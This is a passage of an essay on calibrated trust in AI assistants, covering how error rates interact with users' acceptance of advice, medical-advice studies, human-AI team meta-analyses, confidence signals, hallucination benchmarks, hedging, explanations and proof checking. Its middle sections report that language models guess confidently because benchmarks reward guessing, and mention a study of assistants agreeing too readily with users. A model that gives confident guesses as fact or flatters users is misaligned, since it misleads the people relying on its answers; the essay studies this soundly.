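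The objection limits the scope of calibrated trust more than it undermines the idea. Large decisions usually contain smaller questions with answers, such as which path is shorter, and a hiker whose tool got the distance wrong would be even worse off. The checking rule can also work with rough figures. The woman may be unable to quantify the harm of a missed melanoma, but if she is sure it is at least fifty times the cost of an appointment, she should check an answer that is 96.4 percent likely to be right before acting on it.

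She may also face questions that no test could answer. If the dermatologist finds the mark harmless, the woman might still wonder whether to have it removed, weighing a scar against years of worry. An assistant could help her think about this, but there would be no fact about the right choice for her trust to match. As Benk and Sokol point out, the assistant's advice might also change what she wants, and therefore the standard she would use to judge that advice.

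## Why a more accurate system is not always a safer one

Most questions people ask an assistant have right answers, and the obvious way to protect those people is to build systems that make fewer mistakes. The case for also aiming at calibrated trust rests on four claims: every system in use makes some mistakes, a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, whether people act on an answer depends on what they believe about the system, and those beliefs do not automatically follow its accuracy. If these claims are true, a developer who makes a system more accurate without watching how people respond could leave them worse off.

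### Testing the four claims

Current systems make mistakes, some of them serious. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) identified 15,555 health conversations in the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When people asked about symptoms or the care of a condition, the advice was high-risk in 33 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 12 percent for general health information. More than half of the users in every country received at least one high-risk response, and the advice did not become safer as OpenAI upgraded its models. These figures are rates of high-risk advice,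 not of injury, since some users may have ignored what they read.

Wrong advice causes harm only if someone acts on it, where acting includes doing nothing, as the woman with the mark on her forearm would if she believed it was harmless. But a system that acts without waiting for anyone's approval can cause harm even if no user trusts it, and there are other harms that don't depend on a user's trust.

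Belief and action are less closely linked than the argument suggests, because people also act for reasons other than their beliefs about the system. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* points out that where doctors are scarce, people are more likely to use a model's advice in place of professional care than in addition to it. Someone who can't see a doctor may follow advice she only half believes, and better-calibrated trust would not give her access to one.

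There is stronger evidence that people misjudge how accurate a system is. Readers gave more credit to longer explanations, people with no information about quality delegated too much to bad systems, and repeated success can make each new answer easier to accept. But accuracy does have some influence, since participants in a study by Erlei and colleagues avoided bad systems once they could see accuracy scores. The argument therefore depends on how wrong people's beliefs must be to cancel out the benefit of an improvement in accuracy.

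### How fewer errors can mislead more people

Let $e$ be the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and $s$ the share of those wrong answers that people accept. The share of all answers that mislead someone is

$$\text{harmful acceptances} = e \times s$$

Suppose an assistant gets 10 percent of its answers wrong. Its users have seen it fail and often check its answers, so they accept only 40 percent of the wrong ones, and 4 answers in 100 mislead someone. The company then releases a version that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Users rarely catch a mistake, so they stop checking and accept 90 percent of the wrong answers. Now 4.5 answers in 100 mislead someone, although the system makes half as many errors.

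In general, a new version misleads people more often than the old one if

$$e_2 s_2 > e_1 s_1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{s_2}{s_1} > \frac{e_1}{e_2}$$

Halving the errors does more harm than good only if the share that people accept more than doubles. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the new version is certain to mislead people less often if $e_2$ is smaller than $e_1 s_1$, which is 4 percent in the example. A version with 0.5 percent errors would mislead people at most 0.5 percent of the time, even if they accepted everything it told them.

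Greater accuracy is more likely to increase harm where users now check a system's advice carefully, as a good radiologist might, because they could become much less careful. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people already accepted between 56 and 65 percent of the wrong advice. If users accept 60 percent of a system's errors, cutting those errors by more than 40 percent will reduce the number they accept, even if they accept every error that remains.

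The formula counts errors per answer and weights them equally. If people ask the system with 0.5 percent errors ten times as many questions as they asked the first one, and accept every answer, it will mislead them more often in total. They may also start asking it about more dangerous things.

Caution has a price too, because people who reject wrong answers usually reject some right ones as well. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that they reject, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $K$ the loss from rejecting a right one. The average loss per answer is then

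$$e s L + (1-e)\, r K$$

Suppose users of the first version reject 30 percent of its right answers, users of the second reject 5 percent, and users of the third reject none. The table shows the results for 100 answers, with $K$ set to 1, roughly the cost of an unnecessary appointment.

| Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total loss if $L$ is 20 | Total loss if $L$ is 50 |
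|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 27 | 107 | 227 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 94.75 | 229.75 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The second version misleads people slightly more often than the first but saves them many needless appointments. It is worse overall only if misleading someone is more than 44.5 times as bad as sending them to a needless appointment.

Harmful acceptances can rise even when trust is perfectly calibrated. By the checking rule in the previous section, a user who would lose 1,000 from a mistake and pays 20 for a check should check any answer that is less than 98 percent likely to be right. If her assistant is right 97 percent of the time, she checks everything, and no errors get through. If an update raises its accuracy to 98.5 percent, she stops checking, and 1.5 percent of the answers mislead her. Her average cost per question falls from 20 to 15, so she gains from the update.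 But if the user is a doctor who saves the effort of checking while her patients suffer the mistakes, the update leaves the patients worse off.

These examples use invented numbers. They show that better accuracy can lead to more harm, but they do not show how often it happens.

### When errors move to where people trust the system

How many errors people accept also depends on which cases the errors affect. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98 percent of the time but makes errors on elderly patients.

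Suppose she sees 1,000 patients with each version. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, whose results she checks. If she catches four out of five, 10 errors reach patients. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, whose results she has stopped checking. She catches none, so 20 errors reach patients, twice as many as with the old version.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in a game. Players recruited online had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get a guaranteed right answer, but then they earned nothing. A player who accepted all of Marvin's advice would break even on average, so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin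 failed. It might, for example, be wrong about every blue square.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some players, the update introduced no new kinds of error. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than before. For others, Marvin now failed on objects they had learned to trust it with, and they did worse than people whose Marvin had not improved. Their results stabilized once they had learned the new pattern.

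The researchers also measured how often retraining causes this problem. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then calculated the share of the first model's right answers that the second also got right. With one type of model for predicting deaths in hospital, more training improved performance overall, but the new version was right in only 40 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. Developers can reduce such disruption by adding a penalty during training:

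$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the usual measure of error, $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight of that penalty. A small weight preserved more of the old version's correct answers with little loss of accuracy, while a large one could make the new model noticeably less accurate.

In a follow-up, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training a model for the results that it achieves together with its user. In their setting, a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\beta$. The user can accept the model's recommendation at no cost, or solve the problem herself at a cost of $\lambda$, in which case she is right with probability $a$. If she is rational and believes the model's stated confidence, she accepts when that confidence is at least

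$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

For a user who is always right, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 75 percent. Suppose two models are each confident enough to meet it in 80 of 100 cases. One answers 76 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20 correctly, or 90 percent overall. The second answers 79 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 correctly, or 89 percent overall. The user solves the 20 uncertain cases herself, so the only mistakes left are in the answers she accepts. She ends up with four mistakes if she uses the more accurate model and one if she uses the other.

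Training models in this way had mixed results. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 69.3 percent while the average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the payoff from the simulated decisions fell, although the method mostly improved expected utility, a related score that also rewards a model for putting a high probability on the right answer. The work shows that the most accurate model need not be the best adviser for a person, but it did not produce a reliable way to train a better one.

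The users in these calculations were also simulated, and real people may not follow the threshold. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident recommendation could be dangerous, because systems can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change. Both papers are older and cover small models with a narrow task. A general-purpose assistant may have no pattern of errors simple enough for a user to learn, which puts the woman with the photograph at a considerable disadvantage compared with the players.

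### Good advice that people could not use

A system can also be accurate without its users benefiting. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave them short descriptions of medical problems to imagine having at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever it liked, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

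When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

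Some of the loss occurred because users left things out. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69 percent of the conversations, well below their score when they had the full description. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

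An even larger loss came afterwards: 69 percent of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but only about a third of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

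The gap between models and users may look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if any of the conditions in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so whoever named more conditions had an advantage. The results for choosing an action do not have this weakness, and the gap there was smaller.

Only some of these failures concern trust. Users had to judge which of the model's suggestions to trust, and those who dropped a correct one relied on the model too little. But a user who doesn't mention her stiff neck because she doesn't know it matters would get no better advice even if her trust were perfectly calibrated. The trial is strong evidence that users don't automatically benefit from a model's accuracy, but weaker evidence that poorly calibrated trust is the reason.

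The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether such gains would help real users, and tests without users suggest that one of the causes persists. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested how well 11 models, including GPT-5.5, judge the urgency of patients' problems. The models often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for information they needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors normally get this information by taking a patient's history. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one they finally accepted.

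People with medical training sometimes get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, those who had a model's help ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those who didn't. The results for doctors are less clear. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes one trial in which 50 doctors scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 92 doctors deciding how to treat patients scored 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case.

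### Do people and systems do better together?

Single trials can mislead, so researchers also pool the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

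The combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The differences are given in standard deviations so that experiments with different scores can be compared. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of the two was 0.23, which is small by the usual conventions.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI system, adding the system produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI system was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks:

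| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI system was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the system, while people who are worse than the system have little basis for overriding it. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the people who most need advice will find it hardest to calibrate their trust.

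Results also varied by task. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. The loss may also have been shrinking over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

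Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI system by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need confirmation. Even so, more capable systems have not removed the loss.

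These comparisons put the combinations at a disadvantage in one respect, because they measure them against whichever of the two did better in the experiment, which nobody knows in advance. The averages also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so a loss does not necessarily mean anyone was less safe. They also do not show whether people trusted the systems too much or too little.

### The argument for accuracy alone

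Someone who thinks developers should concentrate on accuracy can use these results against calibrated trust. If people make a good system worse, it seems perverse to spend years teaching them to use it properly when it would be simpler to improve the system further and let it decide. The AI system in the hotel-review task was right 73 percent of the time by itself, while people using it were right 69 percent of the time. Bean and colleagues cite similar findings about experts, including a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and worse than the system did alone.

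The argument is convincing for tasks that resemble the experiments. A website that removes fake reviews can measure how often a system is wrong by testing it every month on thousands of reviews whose origin is known. The website can also restore any genuine review the system removes. If the system is more accurate than the website's staff, having them approve each decision may only add errors, and they would do more good by handling complaints and rerunning the tests.

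Even there, the overall error rate may not be enough. Ferrario and colleagues note that good average performance can hide higher error rates for some groups of people. A system that was right about 98 percent of reviews could still remove most of those written in a regional dialect.

Medical advice to the public is different, because the user cannot leave the whole task to the model. Only she can describe her headache, and she also has to decide whether to go to hospital. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, they used complete descriptions written by doctors, so the 94.9 percent score is not what people would have got if they had simply trusted the models more. A better model could improve accuracy in real conversations by asking the right questions.

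*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) applies a similar objection to systems that decide, without a doctor, how urgently patients need care. It argues that success in medical exams does not show that a model is fit for this job, because the examiner has already gathered the facts of the case. It also mentions a model that scored higher than doctors overall but was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The higher overall score therefore does not show that the model would be safer for patients with those conditions.

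One option between asking a person to approve everything and leaving people out is to let the system handle the parts of a task that tests show it does well and give the rest to people. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance like this. They showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the system working alone, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, but they may also have differed in other ways.

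Taking the user out of a decision also means that someone else must decide how far to trust the system. If a hospital lets an AI system sort photographs of skin marks without review, its managers make that choice for every patient. Unlike the patients, they can test whether their trust is justified. But if the system made errors on 0.5 percent of the test photographs and the true rate on patients' own phone pictures is 3 percent, all of those errors get through because nobody reviews the answers.

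## What helps users tell right answers from wrong ones

Human reviewers make a system safer only if they can pick out its wrong answers. Designers have tried to help reviewers by showing them the system's confidence, adding explanations and sources, and making them think before they see the advice. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. An intervention can fail by making people reject right advice as well as wrong advice.

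### Measuring a model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the model's confidence, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. This requires no extra computation. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. The model divides its probability among "harmless", "benign" and "nothing to worry about", for example, so each wording can look improbable even if the model would almost never give a different verdict.

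Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The system answers the same question several times, a second step groups the answers by meaning, and the share that agree becomes the confidence score. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The method works well on invented details, which tend to change between attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model three times for Kalai's birthday. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time, so Bhattacharya and colleagues also ask questions that should change the answer.

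A user can also ask the assistant how sure it is. A user can do this with any assistant in a few seconds, but the stated confidence is also generated text, and someone has to test whether the assistant is right more often when it says it is more confident.

Training can make the first of these signals less informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, when it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewarded some responses over others.

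### Why models guess

A system can also use its confidence without showing it to users, by answering "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. Researchers call this abstention. Users don't have to spot errors in the answers the system withholds, but some of those answers would have been right.

Kalai and colleagues explain in two parts why models abstain too rarely, beginning with pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from her name. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they predict that a pretrained model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

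Later training ought to fix this, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Developers choose between models partly by their test scores, so they favour models that guess.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns below show their scores in points per 100 questions, each with a different penalty for wrong answers.

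| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than the other model but makes nearly three times as many errors. With either penalty, o4-mini ranks lower. Both models also score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

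The rule for acting on an answer that nobody can check also applies to a model that has to decide whether to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs $L$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

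The penalty for a wrong answer should be very large when a walker wants to eat a mushroom and close to zero when someone wants ideas for a pub quiz, so no single test score can suit both. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper in *Nature*, therefore proposes writing the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

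Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple check on four large models. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows percentages of all questions, calculated from their reported scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
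|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 right ones. Most users would welcome that, but all four models would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The check also requires running the model three times for each question.

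The researchers then added a scoring rule to each question. One version offered half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. The models' scores improved even without the check. Under that penalty, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. With larger rewards for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero. They still guessed too often, even though the question stated the reward for abstaining.

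The experiment supports the claim about incentives because it shows that the scoring rule determines whether a useful check looks like an improvement. It does not show that developers would build models that guess less if the tests changed. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

### How often current models admit ignorance

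Some tests already penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

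Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision without the questions that had become too easy, put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but came third with 46. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown, in which the last column includes partial answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
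|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, as is plainly the case for medical questions.

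Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. When Claude Fable 5.1 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69 percent of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results before the revision, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of about 86 percent. The lowest rate in October 2026 was 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. But Argon is missing from the top three by overall score, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

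These figures measure factual recall, which is quite different from judging a photograph of a mole. They also don't account for how users respond to the answers. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 7 percent of Gemini 4 Carbon's were wrong, compared with about 24 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's. People who get used to an assistant that admits ignorance may reasonably stop checking the answers it does give, and they will then accept nearly all of the 7 percent that are wrong.

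### Telling users about the doubt

An assistant can express doubt when it answers, rather than answering plainly or refusing. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt. According to the summary in tianpan.co's *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026), a blog post for software developers, first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree less with wrong answers and raised the accuracy of their decisions. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had no statistically significant effect. The post attributes the difference to people responding more to a system that presents the doubt as its own. However, first-person wording also makes an assistant seem more like a person, which Heersmink and colleagues consider a reason for misplaced trust.

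Hedged wording can help users only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and people accept 90 percent of its plain answers and 50 percent of its hedged ones. Without any hedging, they accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, making 74 good decisions. If the assistant hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones, the total rises to about 76. If it spreads the same 20 hedges evenly, across 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, the total falls to about 69. If it hedges every answer, the total falls to 50.

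Even the well-placed hedges helped only a little in this example. People accepted about five fewer wrong answers but also about three fewer right ones. A developer who reported only the drop in wrong answers would make the method look better than it is.

Some systems have another source of information about their own reliability, because they retrieve documents before answering. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, built one called CERTA that estimates certainty from how well the question, the retrieved passage and the answer fit together. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system compares two vectors $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

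$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

One version of CERTA gives the language model the score for the question and passage, explains what the score means, and instructs the model to be honest about its certainty. A more elaborate version has the model draft an answer, scores all three pairings of question, passage and draft, and has the model answer again using the average. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the model is told that its certainty is 0.7.

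Di Scala and colleagues tested CERTA with GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Small-3.1 on 30 questions, each with a relevant passage, an incomplete one and an irrelevant one. The questions covered facts, personal preferences, moral choices and situations that invite flattery. They report that CERTA helped identify uncertain answers, was less likely to agree too readily with users, and was cautious about moral judgments.

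The scores are an imperfect measure of certainty because a high score shows that a passage is on the topic, not that it supports the answer. "The mark is harmless" and "the mark is not harmless" contradict each other, but their vectors may lie close together because the sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. Di Scala and colleagues have left research with users for later, so it is not yet known whether people trust CERTA more appropriately than an ordinary assistant. Their demonstration lets users choose whether, when certainty is low, the system replies as usual, replies only "I don't know", or falls back on what the model learned in training. The last option produces an answer even though the system has found no good evidence for one.

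Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer so that readers know where to look, for example by colouring words to which the model gave a low probability. The trial results are discouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that cues on single tokens made people agree with the model more, while cues about relations within the answer made them check less for themselves and rely more on the model and its cues. Readers may have assumed that the unmarked parts were confirmed. Buyers in the used-car experiment behaved similarly when separate verdicts on photographs and specifications agreed.

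*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting low-probability words with two other methods. Highlighting changed people's reliance least and worsened their impression of the advice. A word's low probability often has little to do with whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "begin" and "start" in a correct sentence, and assign a high probability to an invented date.

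### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations can increase users' trust in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right, even though they give users reasons to examine. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers gave more credit to longer explanations but became no better at spotting errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) later found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike.

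Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions mainly when it lets people verify the answer. Checking is worthwhile only when it takes less time than it saves on average, and an explanation can shorten the check. Suppose an answer is 90 percent likely to be right and acting on a wrong one would waste 100 minutes. Acting without checking then wastes 10 minutes on average, so a reliable check that takes 15 minutes is not worth making. If an explanation shortens the check to 3 minutes, the check becomes worthwhile.

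Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in experiments with mazes that explanations reduced overreliance when they saved people enough of the work of checking. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow a marked route with a finger and see whether it hits a wall. People can solve a small maze at a glance, so an explanation saves them little work.

An explanation of why a mole is harmless does not make the diagnosis easier to check for a patient without medical training. It might mention an even colour and a regular border, and the patient could look for both, but she would still have to know whether those features are enough to rule out melanoma. The explanation can therefore make her more confident in the diagnosis without helping her judge whether it is right. A dermatologist can check the same explanation in seconds, so it can improve the dermatologist's judgment.

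Sources can make answers easier to check for people who don't know the subject. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Other research suggests that this depends on whether people open the sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites findings that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and that they usually trust the answers less after checking the references and finding them inaccurate. Sohn, Hong and Park also mention earlier evidence that citations can make people trust answers too much, while stated uncertainty may make them more cautious. They note that little is known about the effect of combining the two.

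When an AI system links to a 60-page report, its answer looks well supported, but the link saves the reader little work in checking it. If the system instead quotes the two relevant sentences and links to their place in the report, the reader can compare them with the claim in a few seconds. The reader still has to trust that the report is sound and that the surrounding pages do not qualify the quoted sentences.

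Readers don't need expertise to notice contradictions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. If an assistant writes that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and two sentences later that pregnant women should avoid it, anyone can see that at least one statement is wrong. Chen and colleagues' tool for blind users similarly shows where several models disagree.

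Contradictions in an assistant's answers are one of the few signs of trouble that laypeople can use. A developer might be tempted to remove them because they make the assistant look careless, but if the underlying error stays, users lose that sign. With repeated sampling, a system that gets three different answers to a question could instead show all three. Users would have more to read and take longer, and an error that appears in every answer would look more convincing than it does now.

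### Making people think first

Unlike the methods so far, which change what people see, *cognitive forcing functions* change what people have to do. They interrupt quick, intuitive judgment at the moment of decision and push people towards slower, more deliberate thought (*Engaging with AI*, 2025). In an influential experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so companies competing for users have a reason to leave them out.

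Bo, Wan and Anderson tested related ideas with language models. They tried highlighting, a disclaimer about relying on the model's advice, and a method called Implicit Answer, in which the model gave its reasoning but left people to work out the answer. One of their two tasks used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools.

The interventions could reduce overreliance significantly, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, so people also followed less good advice. Implicit Answer helped people keep their own right answers in both tasks, but took significantly more time. The disclaimer was the only method that improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. It also made people's confidence better match their correctness when they followed the advice.

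Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a forced pause reduces the share of wrong answers that users accept from 80 to 60 percent and the share of right answers they accept from 90 to 80 percent. Users then accept 4 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones. Ignoring the time it takes, the pause helps if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one. A hospital might require the pause for decisions about surgery but not for the wording of appointment letters.

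Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence rose more after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after making the right one. Someone who has just talked herself out of a correct answer may therefore be especially unwilling to reconsider, and more thought may not solve this problem.

Thinking first is most useful to people who could reach an answer on their own. The woman with the photograph has no diagnosis to compare with the assistant's, and a 30-second pause will not give her one. But she knows that the mark has grown and that her father had melanoma. Before giving a verdict, an assistant could ask her what a doctor might want to know. Her answers could bring out these facts, so the pause would help inform the assistant as well as her. None of these experiments tested this approach.

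### Checks that replace trust

For some questions, users don't need to judge the source, because a mechanical check settles whether the answer is right. Mathematics is the clearest case. Lean is a computer language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. Its core accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how confident the accompanying text sounds.

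In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs that Lean had verified. A mathematician reading a verified proof can rely on the checking program, which is far smaller than a language model and does the same thing every time, without estimating how often OpenAI's model makes mistakes. Someone has to check the other manuscripts by hand, and a subtle gap on one page can invalidate everything after it.

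Lean can check that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses what the author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction stops there, so $2 - 3$ equals $0$. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore mean something different from the same line in a textbook. A theorem can also have a condition that nothing meets. Suppose someone wants to prove a result about all temperatures below zero but declares temperature to be a natural number. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion about such temperatures.

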